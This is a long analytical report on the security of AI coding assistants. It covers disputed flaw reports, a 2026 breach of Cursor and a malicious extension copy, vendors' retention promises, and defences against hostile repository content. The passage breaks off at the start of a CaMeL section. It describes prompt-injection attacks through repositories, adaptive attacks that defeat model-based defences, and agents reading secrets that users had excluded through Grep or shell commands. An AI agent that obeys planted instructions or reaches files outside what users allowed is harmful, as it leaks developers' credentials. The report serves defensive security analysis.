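In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor argues that customers choose which repositories, prompts, rules and tools to bring into the product, and that it gives them controls for managing that choice. Its bug bounty programme therefore generally excludes attacks that require the customer to have already brought in hostile material. Cursor also points out that Mindgard's attack worked only on Windows and only if the repository contained a suitable program. It recommends workspace trust, which opens unfamiliar folders in a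 restricted mode.

Cursor gave similar reasons for closing Manifold's July report. It said that the user had to clone or open an attacker's repository and that Manifold had not shown a way around workspace trust. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026) reports that the security company LayerX found that any extension installed in Cursor could read the user's stored keys. Cursor reportedly took the same position on extensions, replying that users were responsible for deciding what to trust. The problem remained unresolved on 28 April.

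The vendors' argument has some merit, because developers routinely run other people's code and no editor can make a hostile program safe once someone has chosen to run it. Cursor also warned in its 2025 documentation that the list of commands an agent could run without approval was not a security control and could be bypassed, and it advised users to review every command.

The researchers answer that users can take responsibility only if they are given a real choice. Wiz argues that approval means little if the approval window names the wrong file. Manifold replies that cloning repositories is what a coding agent is for, and that the flaw Cursor fixed in 2025 also required cloning a repository first. Cursor gave that flaw a CVE number and a severity score of 8.8.

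The researchers have the better argument about flaws that take effect before the developer answers the trust prompt. A developer who has not yet answered has not accepted any risk, and may have opened the project only to decide whether to trust it. There is also a precedent, since Sonar found the same kind of trust bypass in older versions of VS Code and JetBrains' editors, and both bypasses have CVE numbers from 2021 and 2022. Cursor's advice about workspace trust is more relevant to the flaw Mindgard reported, but that setting protects only users who have turned it on.

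GhostApproval is harder to judge because the user did trust the folder. But trusting a project enough to work on it is different from agreeing to change a login file elsewhere on the machine. AWS, Google and Cursor all decided to fix the problem.

The vendors' actions suggest less disagreement than their statements do. Cursor changed its software after both reports it had labeled out of scope or informative, and Claude Code now warns about links. Such labels do affect whether customers hear about a flaw. Cursor did not publish an advisory for the July fix, and that build does not appear in its July list of changes, according to Mascellino. Manifold noted that people still running an older version would learn of the flaw from an advisory.

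One customer's security team stopped staff from using Cursor after Mindgard's report because it could find no statement from Cursor that the flaw had been fixed. The customer had tested a recent version and found that the attack no longer worked, but needed confirmation from Cursor to show the people who approve software. In Cursor's *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a Cursor employee confirmed that the company had changed how it located Git, called the complaint fair and promised to work on communicating such issues.

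### The theft from Cursor in autumn 2026

Cursor published its main account of the attack, *An update on our recent security incident*, on 13 November. The intruder used an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran models for the company. Cursor says that Fireworks exposed the key. The intruder did not break into Cursor's product or trick a model.

The key opened a storage area that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. It held a limited set of agent traces, mostly from 2025, which are records of what coding agents did in past sessions. The traces came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to use the data for training. The key gave the intruder read-only access, which was enough to copy the data.

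The rest of the attack depended on what the traces contained. Cursor had failed to remove credentials from a small number of them, and the intruder used some of these to get into several online services that Cursor's staff used. From there, the intruder reached:

- archived Cursor source code that was not in production, some of it containing business contact details
- some customer support data and emails, including credentials that users had sent to the support team
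- product usage figures and contact details
- summaries of some conversations with coding agents.

On 29 October, an intruder used a stolen credential for the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace to replace Anthropic's Claude Code extension with a malicious copy. Anthropic had not published the copy, and it never appeared in Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. Developers who tried to install the genuine extension through Cursor's marketplace could have received the malicious copy.

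According to Cursor's *Security notice* from the same day, the copy collected information about the machine, including the user's name and working folders, and sent it to the attacker. It also tried to set up remote access that would survive a restart, but on most machines this failed because the extension lacked administrator rights. It still added the attacker's login key and left background scripts behind, so removing the extension might not clean the machine.

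The malicious copy was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users requested the affected versions. Cursor has not published how many installed it. The first notice listed only version 2.1.313 as malicious, but the November account also lists 2.1.312, so anyone who checked their machine using only the first notice may have missed 2.1.312.

Cursor took the extension marketplace offline, rebuilt it and had the attacker's server shut down. It replaced the credentials used across its internal systems, cut off Fireworks' access to shared data and moved all its model traffic elsewhere. The intruder's last detected activity was an attempt that Cursor blocked on 1 November.

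Cursor says fewer than 0.05 per cent of users had traces exposed, and fewer than 0.01 per cent of customers had API credentials exposed. Mindgard put Cursor's active users at more than seven million in July. On a base of seven million, 0.05 per cent would be 3,500 people, but this is a rough estimate because Cursor did not publish the total it used to calculate the percentage. Cursor says it has contacted everyone affected.

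The intruder stole old traces, not a codebase index. Cursor says the intruder did not reach customers' code repositories, its production systems or current model requests. Neither its list of stolen data nor its list of unaffected data mentions embeddings. One could reasonably expect the production systems to include stored embeddings, but Cursor has not said so, and a former user of semantic search would have to ask to be certain.

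The theft could do harm even without an index. An agent's trace can include the developer's request, passages of code that the agent read and the output of commands. Cursor says that the intruder did not get the prompts and code of people who used Privacy Mode, which implies that the traces contained prompts and code from some other users. The intruder could read this material directly, without reconstructing it from vectors. Deleting unused indexes after six weeks, as Cursor used to do, would not have removed it.

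Privacy Mode kept prompts and code out of the stolen traces. It presumably would not have protected a password that a user had emailed to support.

### Known attacks through repository content

On GitHub, Nakibly and Babo found 43 real attempts to attack coding agents through repositories, including one aimed at the Gemini CLI project. Their offline replays do not establish whether any of the original attempts succeeded or whom they harmed.

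The flaw reports do not show how many victims there were. Mindgard, Manifold and Wiz were looking for weaknesses in products, not investigating break-ins, so they would not normally come across people whose machines had been attacked. CISA's entry for Mindgard's flaw records what was known three days after publication and does not rule out earlier attacks that nobody had noticed.

Such attacks could easily go unnoticed. A command that runs while a folder opens may leave no trace in the conversation with the agent, and a developer who later learns that a password was stolen has little reason to connect it with a project they opened weeks before. Even if an investigator finds the hostile repository, it may be hard to tell whether the assistant or the developer ran the code. Cursor could trace its breach because the intruder used keys and services that the company monitored, but a developer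 working alone on a laptop usually has no comparable record.

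## What do vendors promise about indexed code, and do the controls hold?

Customers can't inspect a vendor's servers, so they rely on published terms to know what happens to their code, and on settings and ignore files to limit what leaves their machines. The terms change often, so the table gives a date for each promise. Cursor, for example, revised its data-use page in June and again in July 2026.

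| Service | Does it train on customers' code? | How long does it keep data? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Not with Privacy Mode on | Most model providers keep nothing; Cursor deletes cloud agents' copies when the agent finishes | November 2026 |
| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out | No period given in the announcement | March 2026 |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | No period given in the announcement | March 2026 |
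| Claude Code, personal plans | Only if the user allows it | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | May 2026 |
| Claude Code, commercial plans | Not unless the customer volunteers data | 30 days, or zero by arrangement | May 2026 |
| Augment | No | No period given on its security page | December 2026 |
| GitLab Duo | Not covered in the plan | "Zero-day" retention | Undated plan |
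| Google Gemini Code Assist | Not covered in the exclusion guide | Newly excluded files leave the index within 24 hours | September 2025 |

### Training and retention

At GitHub and Anthropic, the terms depend on the type of account. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train models on what individual Copilot users send and receive, including code snippets and their context. Users can opt out of further collection, but they have to request the deletion of data already collected.

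GitHub doesn't train on the stored contents of private repositories. But when Copilot copies part of a private file into a prompt, that part becomes interaction data, which GitHub may train on. If a developer with a Pro account asked Copilot about the team's refund check, for example, GitHub could then train on that code.

Anthropic's *Data policies* for Claude Code, as of May 2026, made a similar distinction between personal and commercial plans. Zero retention was available on the Enterprise plan, but Anthropic had to turn it on separately for each organisation. If a developer used the built-in command to report a bug, Anthropic received the whole conversation, including code, and kept it for five years. According to Claude Code's documentation from the same month, the program stores readable transcripts on the developer's machine for 30 days by default, so an intruder on that machine could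 read them even if Anthropic had deleted its copies.

A company's contract may not help if an employee signs in with a personal account. In November 2026, Cursor offered companies a policy that blocks personal logins on work computers.

Zero retention also has exceptions that depend on the model. Cursor's agreements stop most model providers from storing requests, but Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 so that automated systems and people can check them for harmful use. Anthropic doesn't train on this data. For customers with Privacy Mode on, requests to these models fail until an administrator accepts the retention policy for the whole team. Zed's *AI Privacy* described the same kind of exception in July, so it comes from the model provider's terms rather than Cursor's.

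Augment Code promises never to train on customers' proprietary code, and in December 2026 it said that an indemnification clause in its terms backed its data protection commitments. Such a clause may compensate customers if the company breaks that promise, but it doesn't help them detect the breach. Since Augment stores the code itself, the missing retention period matters more than it would for a company that keeps only vectors.

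GitLab's *Duo Context Exclusion* is a planning document, so GitLab may not have built the controls as described. It proposes letting administrators choose which paths Duo may not process, and removing newly excluded files from GitLab's stored data within about 30 minutes. Google's guide to excluding files from Gemini Code Assist allows 24 hours for the same step.

### How Cursor's wording changed

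Cursor used to offer two levels of privacy. According to Defra's *Cursor*, a guide from the UK environment department, Cursor stored no code on its servers under Privacy Mode (Legacy), while ordinary Privacy Mode let it store some encrypted code for features such as background agents. ConductAtlas recorded that Cursor removed the legacy option from its data-use page on 10 June 2026.

The same revision added that the model provider or Cursor may store a prompt for investigation if it triggers an abuse detector, even with Privacy Mode on. In June, Cursor gave no fixed period for this storage and referred users to the providers' retention policies.

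Cursor also narrowed its short description of Privacy Mode. In May, it promised that model providers would never store the code or train on it. By November, it promised only that nobody would train on the code, and it listed exceptions to zero retention. The newer wording is more accurate now that some models require storage, but a company that approved Cursor in May did so under the broader promise.

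Cursor's pages also contradicted each other. In April, Cursor acknowledged on its security page that researchers had reversed embeddings in some cases. In May, it wrote on the governance page of its business guide that the vectors "can't be reverse-engineered back to source code". The inversion experiments support the April statement. A reviewer who read only the business guide would have had no reason to ask how Cursor protected the vectors.

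### How Privacy Mode separated requests

Cursor's security page of April 2026 explained how its servers kept private requests apart from those it could store and use for training:

1. The client added a header, a short label that travels with a request, to say whether Privacy Mode was on.
2. A proxy read the header. If it was missing, the proxy treated the request as private.
3. Each service, such as chat or autocomplete, ran in two nearly identical copies, one for private requests and one for the rest. The proxy sent the request to the matching copy.
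4. That copy checked the header again.
5. In the private copy, the ordinary logging functions did nothing. Programmers could log something only by calling a specially named function, and Cursor reviewed those calls to keep code and prompts out of the logs.
6. Background jobs went through separate queues for private and other requests.

The default in step 2 protects users when a new version of the client omits the header, which is a common kind of bug. It would not protect an individual user whose client wrongly reported that Privacy Mode was off, since the proxy and the service rely on the same header.

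As an extra safeguard for teams, the server looked up the user's team and applied Privacy Mode if an administrator had made it compulsory, even when the header indicated otherwise. Some services cached the result for five minutes to save time, and defaulted to Privacy Mode when they had no cached result. The guarantee could therefore take up to five minutes to apply to a new team member.

This is a sensible design, but it governed only what Cursor did with private code after receiving it.

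Cursor's later wording is much less specific. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* quotes the page as it stood on 11 September 2026: "When enabled, we will not train on your data." Cursor also promised "technical controls and contractual requirements" with model providers. Customers that rely on the separate services should ask whether Cursor still runs them as it described in April.

### Subcontractors

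In April 2026, Cursor listed 11 outside services that could see code:

- Amazon's AWS, Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which carried traffic or ran servers
- Fireworks, Baseten and Together, which hosted Cursor's own models
- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Vertex service and xAI, which supplied models.

Two more companies handled material derived from code. Turbopuffer stored the vectors, and Exa, a search company, received web queries that a model might have generated after processing the user's current file.

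Cursor could send background work, such as writing a summary, to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google regardless of which model the user had selected. An administrator could stop requests from going to a provider by putting its models on a blocklist, which Cursor said it applied to all requests.

The list is already out of date because Cursor stopped sharing data with Fireworks after the autumn theft. Cursor's April terms let Fireworks store inputs and outputs from users who shared data, but only while it needed them to improve performance. The intruder stole traces from Cursor's own storage, which that limit did not cover.

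In November, Cursor also offered to keep enterprise customers' processing and storage in the United States for a 10 per cent surcharge on the price of eligible models. The restriction does not cover requests made with the customer's own API key or any external tools the customer connects.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Cursor, Augment and Cognition all advertise a SOC 2 Type II report, which gives an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls, such as how it grants staff access to servers or responds to incidents. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. For a Type I report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on a single date, while for Type II the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

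The company decides which system the report describes. The report must cover security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. Augment Code says its report covers security, availability and confidentiality, which leaves out processing integrity and privacy. Auditors may exclude subcontractors' controls, so a customer should check whether the report covers the companies that run the models.

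SOC 2 auditors test samples of controls against the company's own description. They don't confirm that every log is free of code or that no breach will happen. Cursor had a Type II report in April 2026 and still failed to remove credentials from some of the traces the intruder later stole. SOC 2 also doesn't require auditors to check whether a coding agent follows instructions planted in a README.

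The auditor's full report contains the useful details, including any control that failed during the audit period, but vendors rarely publish it. In May 2026, Cognition's *Trust Center* required visitors to sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing the report. Cursor supplied its report on request in April, along with a summary of its latest penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break in. A solo developer will often see only a badge, while a large customer can check the report for evidence about deletion.

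Augment and GitLab also use ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for the processes organisations use to manage AI and its risks. Coalfire, whose certification arm assessed Augment, is accredited to carry out such audits. GitLab's *Information Security and Artificial Intelligence Management System* defines what its system covers. Certification is therefore better evidence that a company has a process for AI risks than that a particular agent is safe.

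### What an ignore file blocks

An exclusion can keep a file out of the index, out of the prompt or out of reach of the agent's tools, and these are separate protections. A file missing from the index can still enter the prompt if the developer has it open, and a command the agent runs may still be able to read a file that the assistant never adds to the prompt by itself.

Cursor used to have separate ignore files with different levels of protection. In September 2025, it explained that .cursorindexingignore only removed files from the index, so other AI features could still use them. The stricter .cursorignore also blocked the agent's access to files, but Cursor warned that "complete protection isn't guaranteed due to LLM unpredictability".

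Cursor calls its protection for excluded files "best effort". In the forum thread *Excluding files from AI*, started by ManfredKellermann, a prospective customer asked about this phrase and said the lack of a guarantee would rule out Cursor at his company. Staff called the phrase "legally conservative" and .cursorignore "fairly robust", but confirmed that terminal commands could still read the excluded files. The files' contents can also reach a model if the user pastes or selects them.

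That gap remained in September 2026, when Cursor's *Ignore files* warned that terminal commands and MCP tools (external tools connected through a common protocol) might still be able to read ignored files.

Autocomplete was once another gap. In the undated thread *cursorignore not being used*, Cursor staff said that autocomplete ran on any open file, even one that .cursorignore excluded from the index, and that they would work on a way to block it. *Excluding files from AI* later stated that ignored files stay out of the context even when open, which suggests that Cursor added one.

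In *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool* (February 2026), a user reported adding the folder that holds login keys to an ignore file and then asking Cursor's agent about a settings file inside it. The agent refused to open the file but could search its text with the built-in Grep tool. Staff confirmed that the tool ignored .cursorignore and gave no date for a fix. Cursor later wrote that Instant Grep applies .cursorignore during each search, which suggests that the gap has been closed, although the thread records no fix.

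GitHub takes a different approach with content exclusion, which administrators of Business and Enterprise accounts set centrally. GitHub listed these limits in August 2026:

- Edit and agent modes in VS Code and other editors did not support it.
- It did not cover symbolic links or repositories on remote file systems.
- Copilot could still learn about an excluded file indirectly, because the editor might supply the types of its variables or the definitions shown when a user hovers over a name.

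On 2 September 2026, GitHub extended content exclusions to Copilot's desktop app and command-line agent (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention agent mode in editors, so the gap there may remain.

Central settings have an advantage over ignore files because they sit outside the repository. Anyone who can get a change merged can alter an ignore file. Augment says that a line starting with an exclamation mark in its ignore file puts a file that .gitignore excludes back into the index. GitLab's planners also preferred a setting to a file in each repository, mainly for consistency with their other controls.

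Docker's *Ignoring files*, as of November 2026, says that Docker's agent refuses to read or change anything listed in .agentsignore and leaves it out of searches and folder listings. The agent checks the real path, so a symbolic link doesn't get around the block. The page is unusually clear that an agent that can run shell commands can still print the file. Docker tells users to restrict the shell or use a sandbox if they need a firm boundary.

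In Claude Code, a permission rule that denies reading a file blocks the file-reading tool. Anthropic describes the rule's extension to other built-in tools as a "best-effort attempt", according to Freitag's *Claude Code Permissions*. A shell command could still read the file if the user approved it. According to Claude Code's sandboxing guide in May 2026, the optional sandbox also applies these rules to shell commands, and the operating system enforces them.

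Claude Code's manual warned in July that its file-reading tool can still open a file that a developer blocks only in the sandbox's own settings. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* calls this kind of misunderstanding the most common mistake. It recommends that organisations set a central permission rule, which users cannot override, for anything Claude should never read.

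### A secrets file listed only in .gitignore

Suppose the payment service has a file called secrets.json that contains the key for its card processor. The team has listed it in .gitignore so that nobody uploads it with the code, and assumes this also hides it from AI assistants.

A .gitignore entry does help with indexes built from a hosted repository, because GitHub and GitLab can't index a file that never left the developer's machine. But .gitignore has no effect on a file that Git already tracks. If someone committed secrets.json before adding it to .gitignore, the key is in the repository and its history.

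On the developer's machine, the result depends on the product:

| Product | With .gitignore alone | Stronger control | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Outside the text index, but one user's agent read such a file in May 2026 | .cursorignore | Terminal commands and external tools |
| Copilot in VS Code | Outside normal search, unless the developer has the file open | Content exclusion | Agent mode, as of August 2026 |
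| Docker's agent | Hidden from searches, but the agent can open it | .agentsignore | Shell commands |
| Claude Code | No default rule against opening it | A rule that denies reading | Shell commands, unless the sandbox is on, and local external tools |

The Cursor result comes from a test FrankieSimon (2026) described in *Security Issue*. FrankieSimon put a fake secret in secrets.json, listed the file in .gitignore and asked Cursor 3.5.17 to write a small program that needed an API key. The request didn't mention the file, but the agent found and read it. The test shows that .gitignore did not reliably block the agent's access, but FrankieSimon reported only one set-up and one model, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

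Cursor's staff accepted that the documentation needed clarifying. Earlier that month, Cursor's *Ignore files* page had said that files ignored by Git were also "ignored by Cursor's indexing", which is consistent with the test result. By September, Cursor had broadened this to "excluded from AI context". Either the product had changed or the new wording overstated what Cursor excludes. A company could repeat FrankieSimon's test to find out which.

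Another inconsistency is that Cursor's documentation in September 2025 listed secrets.json among the default patterns for its global ignore list, which applies to all projects. If that default had been active in FrankieSimon's set-up, Cursor should have blocked the file whatever .gitignore contained. Developers should therefore check the list on their own machines.

As of September 2025, Google's Gemini Code Assist accepted either .gitignore or its own .aiexclude file to exclude files from most features. For code customization, which adapts suggestions to a company's repositories, it used only .aiexclude. If the team had committed secrets.json by mistake, adding it to .gitignore later would not keep it out of that feature.

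The safest option is to move the key out of the project folder, as Microsoft advised in March 2026. It suggested using a secret manager, a service that stores credentials and supplies them to programs when needed. Microsoft also warned that an agent may be able to read anything the developer can read. A secret manager reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an agent running as the developer might be able to request the key from the manager.

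### What a customer can check

Customers can test exclusions. GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository* describes a test for Copilot in which the user confirms that suggestions appear in an ordinary file, then makes the same edit in an excluded one. The user can also attach the excluded file to a chat and ask Copilot to explain it. New rules can take up to 30 minutes to reach an editor, so an immediate test may fail only because of the delay.

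Such a test can prove that there is a gap but can't rule one out, because it covers only the feature that the customer tried. A file that Copilot Chat cannot explain may still be in the semantic index. An agent that fails to find a fake secret might still find it with a different request or a shell command.

Customers can also observe some of Cursor's controls from outside. An administrator can test whether requests to a model that requires data retention fail before the model is approved. In April, Cursor listed a separate server address for indexing, which a company could have blocked or monitored at its firewall. With suitable tools, a company might also have seen the privacy header leaving its machines, but not which copy of the service received it.

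Customers mostly have to trust vendors' promises about what happens inside the vendors' systems. They cannot see whether a model provider discarded a prompt, whether Cursor's private services logged code, or whether a deleted file is also gone from backups. Cursor said in April that it would not immediately retrain models already trained on a deleted account's data. Contracts and audits make these promises more credible, but they do not let customers check what happened to a particular file.

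Customer-controlled encryption keys are a compromise. Augment says it cannot read an Enterprise customer's data after the customer revokes the key, but Augment needs access to the code to search it while the service is running. Cursor's customer-controlled keys covered embeddings and cloud agents' data in May 2026, but only cloud agents' data by November.

### Confidentiality is not protection from hostile content

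Nearly all these promises concern who may see or keep the customer's code. Privacy Mode doesn't change how an agent responds to a hostile instruction in the card library, and a model provider could still return a harmful command even if it deletes the request immediately afterward.

Cursor's security page of April 2026 mentioned two settings that affect hostile content, both less strict than in VS Code. Workspace trust was off by default, partly because Cursor thought users would confuse its restricted mode with Privacy Mode. Cursor also didn't verify the signatures of extensions from its marketplace, although it planned to. Six months later, an intruder placed a malicious extension in the marketplace.

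Ignore files can reduce how much hostile text an agent reads. If the team listed the card library's folder in .cursorignore, the library's README and code would mostly stay out of prompts. The assistant would then be less useful for work on the library, and the agent would still execute the library's code whenever it ran the payment service's tests.

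## Which defences limit the harm from third-party content?

A team can defend against hostile third-party content at five points: before the assistant indexes it, when a search retrieves it, when the model reads it, when the agent acts, and when someone reviews the resulting code. The early defences mostly depend on a person or program recognising bad content. Limits on the agent's actions work even when nobody has recognised it, and have performed better in tests.

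### Excluding, pinning and reviewing outside code

An ignore file doesn't stop the agent from running the card library's code, so a team that needs the library has to decide which version to trust.

Pinning means recording the exact version of a library that a project uses, so that the code somebody reviewed is also the code that runs later. A Git commit identifier suits this purpose because it changes whenever a tracked file changes. It doesn't cover packages the library downloads during installation, so those need their own pins.

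A pin can also leave out some of the code that runs. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), Codex skips a new or changed hook (a command that runs automatically at a set point, such as the start of a session) until the user has reviewed it. But Codex hashes only the hook's definition, so the script that the hook runs can change without another review.

Waiting before installing new versions is an easy extra precaution. Companies can set Cursor to hold back each new extension version until it has been public for a chosen number of hours, according to Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening*. The malicious copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in October, so a 24-hour delay would probably have kept it off a company's machines. The same delay would also hold back security fixes by a day.

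Manual review is the weakest of these measures. A project can start programs through hooks, skills, external tool settings, editor tasks, environment settings and ordinary executables. Datadog Security Labs points out that a reviewer has to find every hiding place, because an attacker needs only one.

### Workspace trust

When workspace trust is on, an editor restricts what a new folder can trigger until the developer marks it as trusted. The setting mainly protects against projects that run a command as soon as someone opens them.

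Cursor leaves workspace trust off by default in its editor. In April 2026, it explained that users might confuse the setting with Privacy Mode and that the protection was hard to understand, since it guards against a malicious folder but not a malicious extension. Cursor also asked users whether the default should change. On 8 September, its documentation still described workspace trust as "disabled by default". The hardening guide from November advises companies to enforce the setting through device management software but doesn't give the default, so the September documentation is the latest record of it.

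Cursor's command-line agent prompts users to confirm that they trust a new workspace. In the forum thread *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user who works in many folders requested a way to skip this prompt.

The September documentation also warns that restricted mode "breaks AI features" and recommends a basic text editor for untrusted repositories. Developers therefore have to trust an unfamiliar project before the assistant can help them with it, even if they want that help to decide whether to trust the project.

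Snowflake's desktop coding tool is stricter. Until the user trusts a folder, a trust screen replaces the chat and the agent cannot read the files. The project's hooks, external tool servers, skills and AGENTS.md instructions also stay off, though ordinary editing and the terminal still work. This restricted mode is a preview feature. Its weakness is that once the user trusts the folder, the tool silently reloads most of the project's configuration when the files change. If a developer trusts the card library and later downloads an update with a new hook, Snowflake's tool won't prompt them again, whereas Codex would.

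IBM's assistant, Bob, still runs in an untrusted folder, but it ignores the project's settings and tool servers and asks before every tool call, according to IBM's *Workspace trust*. The model can still read hostile text, but the user can block any tool call it then attempts. Zed similarly does not apply a new project's settings, or start the language servers and external tool servers configured there, until the user trusts the project.

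Even a good question about whether to trust a project protects the user only until they answer it. Datadog Security Labs found that settings inside a trusted project could make both Codex and Claude Code start a program from the repository without asking for approval, before the developer had typed anything. It advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. The question can also come too late, as it did with the Git flaws that Manifold published in September. Heaton (2026), in *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, advises against pointing an agent at a project received as a zip file just to find out what it does.

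In the Contagious Interview campaign, which Microsoft has described, fake recruiters convinced developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and VS Code then ran tasks from those projects. Three malicious JavaScript packages also installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

### Using a chunk's origin in search

If an assistant recorded the source of each chunk, it could exclude outside code from its results, rank it lower or label it for the user. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that provenance, the record of a text's origin, is among the few signals that attackers cannot easily manipulate. Rewording a function until it passes a filter does not change the fact that it came from outside the team.

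The assistant could rank chunks by multiplying each one's similarity score by a weight. In the earlier refund example, the team's function scored 0.95 and the library's format check scored 0.76. With a weight of 0.8 for unreviewed code, the library's score falls to about 0.61. The library's chunk is then left out of the results only if enough of the team's chunks score higher. For a question about the card processor's message format, that chunk might still rank first, because no other code covers the subject. A much lower weight would hide code that the developer needs.

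Getting a reliable record of where the code came from is harder than the arithmetic. Git records who committed each line, but a former colleague committed the copied library, so Git would attribute it to the team. Someone would have to label the folder by hand, or the assistant would have to recognise the files by comparing their hashes with those of public code.

No vendor discussed here appears to rank unreviewed code lower in search results or record who wrote each chunk of code. Cursor's former index stored no author with its vectors. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, found that platforms rarely show users which sources informed an answer. Claude Code is a partial exception because it lists the instruction files it has loaded, but that list doesn't cover search results.

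Another proposed defence limits the influence of any single source by having the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combining the answers. With five passages and a simple majority vote, two poisoned passages cannot outvote three sound ones that agree. Jha and colleagues explain that this works poorly for code because a search often returns one standard implementation, which leaves no majority to rely on. Two correct functions can also differ on every line, so a program can't easily tell whether they agree.

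Planted insecure code is hard to detect because it can look the same as old insecure code. An assistant writing new code should copy neither, so the distinction hardly matters in that case. But a filter that removed every insecure function would also hide the functions a developer wants the agent to repair.

*CodeSentinel* (2026) describes a detector for hostile instructions in code. The detector uses the code's syntax to find suspicious parts, then scores and alters them before the model reads the file. In the paper's tests, this made attacks succeed less often and kept harmless code useful. The detector handles one piece of context at a time, so it doesn't fully deal with attacks spread across many files or with long agent sessions. It also sometimes renames variables and functions, which can break code if the new names clash with existing ones.

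### Making the model more resistant

Besides labelling outside text and training models to put the user's request first, some vendors run a separate detector for prompt injection. Snowflake, for example, uses vector similarity to compare tool outputs with known injection patterns, but acknowledges that its coverage of new patterns is incomplete.

Tests with a fixed list of attacks make these defences look more effective than they are. *Beyond Pattern Matching* cites two 2025 studies in which attackers adapted to the defence. In one, attacks got past each of the eight published defences tested more than half the time. The other reported attack success rates above 90 per cent against twelve defences.

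Both newer models and attackers have improved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 scenarios each. An attack succeeded if the model made a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker, which was based on Gemini 4 Argon.

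| Model under attack | Resisted 150 attempts | Resisted the full budget of up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted all of the first 150 attempts by attackers based on weaker Gemini models. A model can therefore look safe until someone attacks it with a stronger one. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind conclude that defences should not rely only on hardening the model.

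The figures don't directly measure the risk for a coding agent, because the researchers turned off Gemini's external defences and most scenarios involved everyday tools such as calendars and shopping. The unwanted tool calls were also harmless by design, and a model might refuse more often if a call would leak a password. Still, a few hundred attempts are no great obstacle to an attacker who can test them on a private copy of the victim's set-up and publish only the one that works.

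*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast between the model and the software around it. The researchers used more than 20,000 adaptive attacks to try to extract secrets from nine defence configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each response before the user received it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

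A coding assistant could use such a filter to keep known passwords out of its answers. The filter would not stop a command that sends a password directly to a server, because the password would never pass through the answer.

### Limiting permissions, credentials and network access

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. To answer the question about refund checks, the agent needs to search and read files, but it doesn't need network access or permission to run commands. The system Progent automates this by generating a policy from the user's request and enforcing it on later tool calls, according to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026). Another system, DRIFT, also isolates instructions it finds in retrieved content, then checks later actions against limits set from trusted inputs. These policies protect less when the task itself is risky. If the developer asks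 the agent to run the tests, the policy has to allow the tests, including the hostile one.

Isolation helps limit the harm an agent's commands can do. The agent can run them in a container or virtual machine that holds no passwords and has no internet access. Cutting off the network for those commands would have blocked the planted leak in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, but it would also have broken tasks that need to download packages. A team can avoid that problem by allowing the download first and then running the tests offline.

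Since version 2.0, Cursor has run agent commands on macOS in a sandbox by default. Commands that the user has not put on an allowlist can read and change the workspace but cannot reach the internet, according to Cursor's *2.0 · Changelog*. Snowflake's experimental sandbox covers terminal commands but not file edits, database queries or external tools.

Files can carry an attack out of a sandbox. Docker warns in *Workspace trust* that, in its default set-up, the agent's changes to files appear on the developer's machine immediately. If the agent alters a Git hook or a build file, the developer may later run it outside the sandbox. Jha and colleagues note that a sandbox also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a remote service it has valid credentials for, so removing credentials matters as much as confining the agent.

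Automated agents need the same separation. GitHub's workflows normally run everything in a job with the same level of trust, so a hijacked agent could read secrets, interfere with tool servers and contact any host. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) gives this as the reason for building isolation into its system for running agents automatically. Short-lived credentials also limit the damage from theft. Cursor lets companies give cloud agents temporary tokens instead of permanent keys, so a stolen token soon stops working.

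### Asking a person to approve actions

Human approval is easy to add but becomes less effective with repeated use. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are presumably harmless, but a person who has approved dozens of harmless commands is less likely to notice a harmful one.

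A command is also hard to judge from its text. For example, "Run the tests" doesn't show what the tests contain. According to Jha and colleagues, the command or the files it uses may change between approval and execution.

Cursor's agent can edit most files in the workspace without asking the user for approval, although it asks before changing configuration files. Cursor warns that if a project reloads automatically after each edit, the new code might run before the developer has reviewed it.

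Claude Code's Auto Mode and Cursor's Auto-review can approve actions in the user's place. Cursor calls Auto-review "best-effort" and recommends combining it with controls that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as sandboxes and hooks that block particular commands.

### Keeping untrusted data from choosing actions

CaMeL, a research design, tries to make prompt injection harmless even when a model would obey it. In outline, it works like this:

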